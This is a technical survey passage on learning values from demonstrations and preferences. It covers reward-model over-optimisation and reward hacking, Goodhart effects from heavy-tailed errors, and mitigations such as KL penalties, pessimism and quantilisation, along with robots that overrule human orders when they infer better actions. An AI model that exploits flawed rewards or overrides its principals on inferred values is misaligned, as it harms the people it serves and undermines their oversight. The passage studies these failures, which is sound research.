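A learner usually measures the error in its estimated utility on the demonstrator's behaviour, but the error on its own behaviour is the one that matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The original system produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward function ranks the third output highest, but it looks sound on ordinary behaviour because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. A copy of the original system would average 0.743, while a learner that fully optimised the flawed reward would always produce the third output and get 0.4.

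Suppose the flawed reward overrates the third output by 0.6 and is right about the others. Its average error on the demonstrator's behaviour is then 0.012. The learner produces that output 50 times as often, so the average error on its behaviour is 50 times as large. In general, if the learner does nothing more than k times as often as the demonstrator, the average error on its behaviour is at most k times the average error on the demonstrator's. There is no such limit if the learner does things the demonstrator never did. In a problem with many steps, one unusual action can lead to a series of situations that the demonstrator never visited.

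More data does not always make it safe to choose the option with the highest estimated utility. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a learner that fits a reward to a person's stated preferences between pairs of options. These preferences follow the same exponential rule as Boltzmann-rational choices, and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n), but this measure of error discounts mistakes that the comparisons rarely test. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which a learner that picks the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best option on average, however many comparisons it sees. In their simulations of this case with 10 to 500 comparisons, the measured error shrank as predicted,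 but the learner still chose poorly.

Fitting a policy directly to demonstrations can fail in a similar way. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that a policy can maximise the probability of a set of correct answers and still have almost no value, because fitting those answers perfectly need not constrain how it answers new questions.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

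The best-known early measurements come from language models, which developers often optimise against a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true utility they could measure cheaply, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against those. The language model had already learned from human demonstrations, so it began as roughly a behavioural clone.

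One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. As n increased, the estimated reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. The change in true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is not the rationality parameter.) The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true reward also rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve.

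Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, the true reward rises by a fixed share of any rise in the estimated reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

The optimiser's curse then makes the learner overestimate its improvement, but more optimisation never makes the learner perform worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their reward models must have had some other form.

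*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three methods of choosing a response from up to 405 candidates. The responses chosen with a standard reward model had the highest estimated scores and the lowest true scores.

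Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they could not find a simple rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They show that the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the learner allows itself. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 80.3% for √M. (Log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%.) By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

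Optimising a flawed reward can raise the true reward before lowering it, or lower it from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows both patterns in a model small enough to solve exactly. When the flawed reward overrates rare, bad outputs, optimisation raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. When the flawed reward overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls as soon as optimisation begins. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both cases, so the 2e condition cannot distinguish them.

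A learner that infers utility from behaviour is particularly at risk of overrating actions the demonstrator already takes often. For example, if it mistakes a chess player's habit of taking poisoned pawns for a preference, it can do harm without making moves that are unusual for that player.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the outcome of optimising an estimated reward can depend on how common very large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The estimated reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

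If the true utility V and the estimation error X are independent and neither is heavy-tailed, a learner that optimises the estimated utility U harder gets more V, without limit if V has no upper limit. But if X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high U while staying arbitrarily close to the original behaviour and gaining no true utility.

The larger and rarer an error in the estimated utility, the less the learner has to depart from the demonstrator to exploit it. Suppose that one time in 10,000 the demonstrator does something worthless that the learner overrates by 100. By doing it one time in 100, the learner raises its estimated reward by about 1, and its KL divergence from the demonstrator is 0.036. If the learner instead overrates the act by 10,000 and the demonstrator does it one time in 100 million, the learner can get the same increase by doing it one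 time in 10,000, with a divergence of about 0.0008.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. When they sampled scores from two language reward models, most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text, but using the best they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 at a KL divergence of about 13, too little to be worth exploiting. However, the reassuring half of their theory requires errors to be independent of true utility, which they doubt is the case in practice. The heavy-tailed failure cannot occur if the estimates are bounded, as they are when the learner estimates a probability of winning.

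### Staying close to the demonstrator

The most common remedy is to penalise distance from the demonstrator's policy, π_D. The learner maximises

J(π | R̂) − λ KL(π, π_D)

For a single decision, the solution multiplies the demonstrator's probability of each action by exp(R̂/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A very large λ gives a copy of the demonstrator, and a λ near zero gives full optimisation.

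In the two-move position, the player with β = 10 chooses the better move 73.1% of the time. If the learner estimates the difference between the moves correctly and sets λ to 0.05, it chooses the better move 95.3% of the time, exactly as the player would if β were 30. The learner then wins 59.5% of games, which is 2.2 percentage points more than the player and 0.5 points less than it would win with full optimisation. If it instead estimates a difference of the same size in favour of the worse move, it wins 52.7% of games, compared with 50% under full optimisation.

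The guarantee comes from a general inequality. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and two policies have a KL divergence of K over the whole sequence of decisions, their expected utilities differ by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, the learner can do at most 0.1 worse than the demonstrator, however wrong its estimates are, and at most 0.1 better.

The penalty may only limit how far the learner goes, without improving the direction it takes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Penalising differences in individual actions can also miss large differences in where those actions lead. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the situations the learner visits, as Kwa and colleagues note.

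The remaining problem is how to choose the limit. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Other methods use the estimated rewards themselves. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one of these, Best-of-Tails, which uses the shape of the rewards' upper tail to choose a point between optimistic and pessimistic selection. The paper itself tests a rule that sets the amount of selection from held-out data. A learner that has only demonstrations can hold some back, but these test how well it predicts the demonstrator, not how much utility it produces.

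### Optimising a pessimistic estimate

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by its lowest plausible value and picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose one move has an estimated winning probability of 60%, give or take 2 points, and another has 65%, give or take 10. Their pessimistic scores are 58% and 55%, so the learner plays the first.

If the true values lie within these margins, the learner falls short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's margin. The learner's true value is at least its own pessimistic score, which is at least the other policy's pessimistic score. That score is below the other policy's true value by at most twice the other policy's margin. The 2e condition needs an error limit that holds for every policy, but this bound depends only on the margin for the comparison policy.

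This works well when the comparison policy is the demonstrator's own, because the learner has the most data there. The learner can then fall only slightly below the demonstrator, and it is certain to outperform the demonstrator if some policy beats the demonstrator's by more than twice that policy's margin. In Zhu and colleagues' four-option example, the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, while the ordinary learner's stays at or above 0.1.

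Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to maximum-entropy IRL, assuming that each action has a certain outcome. Their bound grows with the number of possible trajectories, which can be very large. They leave pessimistic learning as an open problem for demonstrators that choose each action by its long-run value, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

A pessimistic learner misses improvements that depend on unfamiliar options. If a player has never sacrificed a queen, the margin around that move may be so wide that the learner never plays it, however strong it is. The margins are also hard to calculate for neural networks. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that the theory requires a bounded family of reward functions, which a neural network may not provide. The margins cover only sampling error, so a learner that misunderstands why a player takes poisoned pawns can have a narrow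 margin around the wrong value.

### Sampling from the demonstrator's best actions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which the learner ranks the demonstrator's possible actions by estimated utility and samples from the top fraction, q. With q = 1, the learner copies the demonstrator. As q approaches zero, it always takes the possible action with the highest estimate.

A quantiliser samples from the top fraction q of the demonstrator's actions, ranked by estimated utility, so it never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrator does. If it samples from the top 10%, the expected cost of relying on it is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the demonstrator, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

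In the two-move position, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 that ranks the moves correctly always plays the better one, because the player chooses that move more than half the time. If it ranks them incorrectly, it plays the worse move 53.8% of the time, twice as often as the player does. The table compares this quantiliser with the other rules. The last column shows how likely a correct ranking must be for the learner to outperform the player on average.

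| Rule | Wins if the order is right | Wins if the order is wrong | Required chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the player | 57.3% | 57.3% | none |
| Penalise distance, λ = 0.05 | 59.5% | 52.7% | 68% |
| Sample from the best half | 60.0% | 54.6% | 50% |
| Optimise fully | 60.0% | 50.0% | 73% |

Quantilisation does best here partly because the chosen value of q suits the example. With q = 0.2 it would be the same as full optimisation, because the player chooses each move more than a fifth of the time.

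Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies the method to human demonstrations. The true reward is the stated reward minus a hidden cost, and the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k. The quantiliser's true reward is then at least

(average stated reward of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose the demonstrations have an average stated reward of 10 and k is 1. If the best half averages 16, the guarantee is 14. If the best tenth averages 25, the guarantee rises to 15, which is more than the demonstrator can be getting. But if the best twentieth averages 28, the guarantee falls to 8, so an intermediate q is best in this case.

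*When to use quantilization* defends the assumption about hidden costs with the intuitive argument that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is less convincing if the learner infers the reward from a demonstrator with bad habits. A player who often takes poisoned pawns often incurs the hidden cost, so k is large.

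The guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. If the stated reward can miss unlimited benefits but only limited costs, Carey proves that either copying or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilisation. If errors in both directions can be unlimited, only copying has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments, using flawed rewards that he chose. One reward encouraged a hopping robot to lean forward, and a learner that fully optimised it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than full optimisation in all three environments, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. In the hopping task, sampling from the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better than imitation, while in a driving task and in video pinball, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only environment where a theoretical guarantee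 applied. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the quantilising rule.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports a clearer success for quantilisation in a small grid, where one tile shows a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. Ordinary reinforcement learners could not overcome the false reward, but quantilisation helped.

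MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The 1/q limit applies to each decision, so it compounds over a sequence of decisions. With q = 0.5, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. The learner can avoid this by ranking whole games instead of single moves, but it then has far fewer examples to choose from. Either way, it cannot make improvements that the demonstrator would never have made by chance.

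### Planning over a shorter horizon

A learner can also limit optimisation by looking less far ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a learner infers a reward and plans with a discount factor γ that is lower than the demonstrator's true one, γ₀. With N recorded state-action pairs from an optimal demonstrator, they bound the learner's loss by the sum of two errors:

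(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(L / 2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

R_max is the largest possible reward. L is a logarithm that increases with the number of states and with the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ.

The first term is the error from inferring the reward with limited data. It increases with γ because a learner that looks further ahead has more policies that might explain the demonstrations, and so can overfit them more easily. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon, which is zero when γ equals γ₀. An intermediate γ may therefore give the smallest total error.

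The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to locate the best horizon. If γ₀ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 times R_max. At γ = 0.99, the bound's first term alone exceeds that limit unless N is more than 20,000 times L.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea with Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and with maximum-entropy IRL. They used four tasks and generated ten environments for each task. Two tasks were set in grids with a few rewarded squares, and in the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The true discount factor was always 0.99. They counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the demonstrator.

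The best discount factor, γ, was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. With limited data, the number of wrong actions usually fell as γ increased and then rose sharply. The best γ was high when demonstrations were very scarce, because a longer horizon let the learner extend what it had seen to nearby states. It fell as data increased, then rose again once overfitting became less of a problem.

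A learner can choose the discount factor γ without knowing its true value. Xu and colleagues tested 20 values, each time fitting a reward to 80% of the demonstrations and comparing the resulting policy's actions with the other 20%. The chosen γ did better than the true γ and almost as well as one picked using the demonstrator's action in every state.

A learner with a short horizon undervalues plans whose rewards come late. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, but at γ = 0.9 it keeps only 12%. A chess learner using γ = 0.9 might win a pawn now instead of starting an attack that wins the game.

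The experiments measure agreement with an optimal demonstrator, which the learner could match but not outperform. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, checking against its held-out actions favours the horizon that best reproduces those actions, including the mistakes.

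## Does unlimited data guarantee an advantage over the demonstrator?

A learner limits its optimisation when it has too little data for reliable estimates. Unlimited data would remove the sampling error in those estimates, but it would not correct a false assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. A learner with such an assumption can do worse as it gets more data.

Suppose the chess player with β = 10 overrates the worse of the two moves by a fixed amount, perhaps because it looks more aggressive. The better move still wins 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. The learner assumes that the player's errors are random, so it plays whichever move it has seen more often.

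| Player overrates the worse move by | Player wins | Learner wins after 3 choices | Learner wins with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 57.3% | 58.2% | 60% |
| 8 points | 55.5% | 55.7% | 60% |
| 12 points | 54.5% | 54.3% | 50% |

With a bias of 8 points, the player still chooses the better move 55% of the time, so a learner with enough data will identify it. With a bias of 12 points, the player chooses the worse move 55% of the time. The learner falls 0.2 points below the player after three choices and 4.5 points below with unlimited data, because it converges on the worse move.

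### When the learner knows what kind of mistakes to expect

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person in every round and can obey or do something else. Each round brings a new set of actions with known features, but only the person knows θ, the weight of each feature in the reward. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by obeying.

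If the robot uses the posterior mean of θ, this advantage is never negative, because obeying is always one of its options and it picks the option that is best by its current beliefs. The guarantee holds on average over the people the robot might be serving, weighted by its prior, so the robot can still do worse with a particular person than it would by obeying.

As orders accumulate, the advantage approaches the person's suboptimality gap. Milli and colleagues prove this for any estimate of θ that converges on the truth. Their proof assumes that the estimate eventually equals θ, but an estimate of a continuous quantity may never equal it exactly. The 2e bound still gives the same result, because e shrinks towards zero. A robot taking orders from the unbiased β = 10 player would eventually follow 73.1% of them, overrule the rest, and gain the full 2.7 points.

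If the person is perfectly rational, the robot can't improve on their orders, so the best robot always obeys. The less rational the person, the larger the robot's eventual advantage, but the more orders it needs, because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the advantage rose more slowly with a less rational person but reached a higher level. In this setting, unlimited data therefore gives the robot the largest possible advantage over any person who is not perfectly rational.

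The robot doesn't need to know how rational the person is (β). Orders determine only the product of β and the weights θ, so a robot that assumes twice the true β infers weights half the true size and ranks the actions in the same order. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate therefore takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes. A robot using the posterior mean may not, because a wrong β changes how much weight it gives to the orders relative to its prior. With unlimited data the prior stops mattering, so this difference should disappear. But a robot that wrongly assumed a negative β would conclude that the person wants the opposite of what the orders suggest.

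Errors about what the person might value are more serious. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about sometimes did worse than it would have by obeying. Including irrelevant features didn't stop the robot from reaching the maximum advantage, because it could learn that their weights were zero.

More data cannot make up for a feature the robot doesn't know about. Suppose each of ten actions has two equally important features, drawn independently from a bell curve, and the robot knows about only one. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations, so if the robot chooses the action that scores highest on the feature it knows, it gains an average of 1.54 from that feature and zero from the other. Choosing the action with the highest total would gain an average of 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. The robot therefore gets 71% of the maximum however many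 orders it sees, and a person who gets 80% would do better choosing without the robot.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect missing features. If the robot has the right features, maximum likelihood can nearly always find weights that make the action in a single order the best one. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether it would have chosen the same action after fitting its weights to that order alone. If it often would not have, it obeys all later orders too. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

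The test detects only orders that no weights could explain, so it can't detect most biases. For example, a large weight on pawns would explain the orders given by a player who takes every poisoned pawn.

### A guarantee for irreversible mistakes

Rounds in Milli and colleagues' model are independent, so no mistake has lasting consequences. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Kosoy, covers problems with many steps, where some actions are traps that ruin every later step. The learner doesn't know the reward or how the environment works, but an advisor knows both. At each step, the learner can act or let the advisor act instead. It starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and it delegates whenever every available action has an expected loss above some threshold.

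Kosoy proves that the learner's utility approaches the best possible as its planning horizon, t, grows, provided the advisor's rationality parameter, β, grows faster than t^(2/3). Utility over the whole future ranges from 0 to 1, so one wasted step lowers it by only about 1/t. An advisor who is equally noisy at every step, however long the horizon, has a β proportional to t. So β can grow faster than the theorem requires even if the advisor's individual choices don't approach perfection.

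One of Kosoy's examples has three actions. The first leads to a trap that never gives any reward, the second earns 0 for the current step, and the third earns 1. Suppose t is 1,000,000 and β is 100,000. An advisor who barely meets the theorem's condition on each choice picks the third action about 52.5% of the time and the second about 47.5%, so it gets little more than half of the available reward. The learner delegates on the order of t^(2/3), or 10,000, steps to the advisor, enough to see which action the advisor prefers. It then takes that action for the remaining 99% of steps and gets nearly all of the reward.

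The same advisor may choose the trap with a probability of at most around e^(−100,000). The theorem therefore allows an advisor to be careless about small losses but not about irreversible ones. It also lets the advisor become unreliable in some "corrupt" situations, such as after someone sabotages the line of communication, as long as the learner can avoid those situations without giving up much utility. If the advisor has beliefs about the environment rather than knowledge of it, the learner does as well as possible according to those beliefs.

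The theorem's central assumption is that the advisor's most likely action is always optimal. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls this rather strong and replaces it with the weaker assumption that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and chooses a nearly optimal action at least some minimum fraction of the time. But in that version the learner can observe the reward directly, so it has no values to infer. Kosoy considers even the weaker assumption unrealistic for people, because it supposes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

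The 12-point bias violates the assumptions behind both results. Milli and colleagues require the player's orders to be Boltzmann-rational, which they are not, and the player's most likely move is the wrong one.

### When the learner assumes nothing about mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this "the easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. Kosoy's account of superimitation also starts from such a table, the demonstrator's complete policy.

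A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person. To do better, a learner needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep or discard. Christiano argues that this model of mistakes is therefore the main part of the problem, and that improving predictive accuracy, as researchers usually do, doesn't show how to build it. A simple model of mistakes may be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

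In 2015 Jacob Cannell, an engineer, disputed this with Christiano at length. Cannell thought the easy problem was easy and might take about 100 lines of mathematical code to solve. He argued that a learner with unlimited data and computing power could search through every combination of a utility function and a planning process, and keep the one that best explained the person's behaviour.

Christiano replied that the part of the model labelled "utility function" would not have to contain what the person values. It might assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the model predicts the person will take. That would fit an imperfect person better than any realistic goal combined with good planning, because a model of a good planner keeps giving low probability to mistakes that the person makes.

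He expected most existing IRL methods, given unlimited data and a detailed enough description of each situation, to converge on the "modal human policy", which takes the person's most frequent action in each situation. Under the log-odds formula, if the learner can assign a separate value to every action in every situation, the best-fitting values reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the most frequent action gets the highest value. For the unbiased chess player, this policy wins 60% of games and closes the whole gap. For the player with the 12-point bias, it wins 50%. Unlimited data can therefore remove all of a demonstrator's random errors while preserving every error the demonstrator makes more often than any alternative.

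Cannell proposed testing this on Atari games. An imitator trained on expert play would learn the experts' errors and level off at their ability. An IRL learner might infer that the experts want a high score, and then play nearly as well as an agent trained on the score.

Christiano agreed that the IRL learner would probably play better than the imitator, but he credited the learner's prior rather than the data. A game's score is a simple function of what appears on the screen, so a learner with a strong prior for simple rewards may infer the score and treat moves that don't fit it as mistakes. The more weight the learner gives to the data, the more it will favour a reward that also explains those moves. Christiano therefore expected existing methods to fall short of perfect play in all but very simple environments, even with unlimited data.

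Cannell conceded that his simplest model could not keep the reward separate from the model of the world, and proposed stronger assumptions. The learner would limit its world model to roughly the complexity of the cortex, and would train it on situations in which nobody acts before inferring a reward. He came to suspect that fully carrying out this approach would require reverse-engineering the brain. Christiano expected the details to become messy, and did not know whether the resulting systems could compete with more directly designed ones. The two still disagreed about how hard it was to supply the right assumptions, but Cannell's revised proposal no longer relied on data alone.

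### Why any goal can explain any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong later proved a general version of Christiano's point. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner observes only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly that policy.

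A chess player might play well but always take an undefended pawn, even when it is a trap. At least four pairs would produce this player's moves.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What a learner would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Plans well, but misjudges poisoned pawns | Play to win and leave poisoned pawns alone |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly | Copy the player |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward is | Anything |
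| To lose | Reverses the goal, then chooses like the first player | Play to lose |

All four pairs predict every move the player will ever make, so watching more games can't help a learner choose between them. Watching the player in new tasks doesn't help either, because each planner can be as strange there as it was in the old tasks. A learner could resolve the ordinary ambiguities of IRL this way if the person were perfectly rational and the tasks were varied enough.

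Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible for any policy. For example, suppose that one of two moves is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which. Its safest option is to choose at random, which loses 0.5 on average. Since every reward function is compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour, watching the demonstrator doesn't help the learner do better.

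### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results like this usually depend on treating all explanations as equally plausible, so scientists escape them by preferring simple explanations. That preference is not enough here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Kosoy does, and show that "wants to win, but misjudges poisoned pawns" is not much simpler than the alternatives.

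Suppose the true planner and reward together take 9,000 bits to describe. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the policy can't take much more than 9,000 bits to describe. A few more bits are enough to turn the policy into a contrived planner-reward pair. One pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Another combines a reward for following the policy with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third uses the negative of that reward and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each of these pairs is within a few bits of the shortest possible explanation.

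The pair in which the player wants to lose is just as hard to exclude. A program can turn the true pair into this one just by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The true pair of planner and reward is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it contains information that the policy lacks, such as exactly how large each mistake is in each situation. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to account for these differences. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and sometimes change when people hear an argument, so any particular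 set of judgements takes extra bits to specify.

Under a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit, a true pair 20 bits longer than a contrived one starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Data never changes these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, and Mindermann and Armstrong present it as a conjecture. The whole result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. In any case, designing a language around the true pair would require knowing the true pair.

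They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what a person values or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People appear to share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. Milli and colleagues' robot has one such assumption built in, which is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

### When the model is nearly right

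A practical learner makes assumptions about the demonstrator's mistakes that are never quite true. Most IRL methods treat the demonstrator as optimal, as Boltzmann-rational or as following the maximum-entropy model. As an article on AIhub points out, models this simple will be wrong in most situations.

Steinhardt and Evans show how a small omission can mislead a learner for as long as the behaviour continues. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working reduces her utility by 1 unit, each day of delay reduces it by a tiny amount, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the task but puts it off until the last day.

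One learner models Alice as rational apart from random noise. After she waits for six days, it assigns a very high probability to the reward not being worth the work to her. When she finishes the task on the ninth day, its estimate only returns to about where it began, because it now explains all her behaviour as noise. A second learner, which allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the difference between the two learners. Skalse and Abate report that research on how much behaviour reveals about preferences had covered only people who discount the future at a constant rate, which excludes people like Alice.

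Small errors in a learner's model matter especially when the person it observes has long-term plans. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person works towards the goal, it might get only 98% right. More data on people like this would then strengthen the evidence that they enjoy boring tasks.

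*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about how wrong the inferred reward can be when the human model is slightly wrong.

The discouraging result applies to any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Whatever model the learner uses, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to that model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half its maximum possible value.

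In the simplest example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and its reward favours low numbers. It also greatly overrates a range of numbers close to 1, so narrow that it hardly affects the demonstrator's policy. But if the learner's only observation falls in that range, the learner infers a preference for high numbers.

This construction puts a bias on exactly the actions the learner happened to see, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to arise in practice. It also depends on an unrepresentative record. A demonstrator like this would seldom pick a number from the sliver, so nearly all the choices in a long record would be other numbers.

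The encouraging result has a short proof in the data limit. Let π_D be the demonstrator's policy, and let π_θ be the learner's model of how a demonstrator with reward weights θ would behave. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the weights θ̂ for which the model's predictions are closest to π_D, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Hong and colleagues assume that the model is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that moving the weights away from the best fit worsens the predictions by at least c/2 times the square of the distance, for some positive constant c. If θ* is the true set of weights, then

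(c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ KL(π_D, π_θ*) − KL(π_D, π_θ̂) ≤ KL(π_D, π_θ*)

so the squared error is at most 2/c times the model's own error, KL(π_D, π_θ*). If the model improves until its divergence is a quarter of what it was, the bound on the error in the weights falls by half. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, so more data does nothing to tighten it.

We can test the bound on the chess player with the 12-point bias. If the learner's Boltzmann model had the true values of the moves, it would predict that the player chooses the better one 73% of the time. The player actually chooses it 45% of the time, a divergence of about 0.175. For a choice between two moves, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the relevant range of predictions, here 0.197, so the bound allows an error of up to 1.33 in the log-odds. The actual error is 1.2, which corresponds to 12 percentage points of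 winning probability. This is enough to reverse the order of the moves, which are only 10 points apart.

Log-concavity roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a grid of nine squares can violate this assumption. In their example, going up is the best action when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Where the assumption fails, a learner that relied on the bound could be badly wrong without any warning.

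For two common biases, they also bound the model's error by the size of the bias. If the demonstrator misjudges how the environment works, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the demonstrator's largest error about the probabilities of what will happen next. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier on Δ is 25,000, so the formula shows that the error shrinks with the bias but says little about its size.

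Their experiments were more reassuring than these constants. In small grids, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In a lunar-landing game, others misjudged the effect of the thrusters or had not finished learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

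Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players often crashed before they had travelled far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The researchers gave it a series of models of the player, from nearly perfect to closely realistic, and its estimates improved as the models became more like the real players.

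The reward in these experiments had only one unknown number, and the experiments measured the error in that number, not whether a learner acting on it would outperform the players. The researchers also knew where the landing pad was when they built the human model, so they could tell which landings had missed. A learner that observes only behaviour doesn't have this information. It can check how well its fitted model predicts the demonstrator, but the bound depends on how well the model would predict the demonstrator given the true reward. In the chess example, the learner's fitted model reproduces the player's 45% exactly by rating the better move 2 points worse.

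Christiano warns that accuracy in predicting what a person will do leads only to imitation. Hong and colleagues can still recommend more accurate human models because they mean accuracy in predicting what a person would do given a particular set of values, which is much harder to measure.

### Learning how the demonstrator errs

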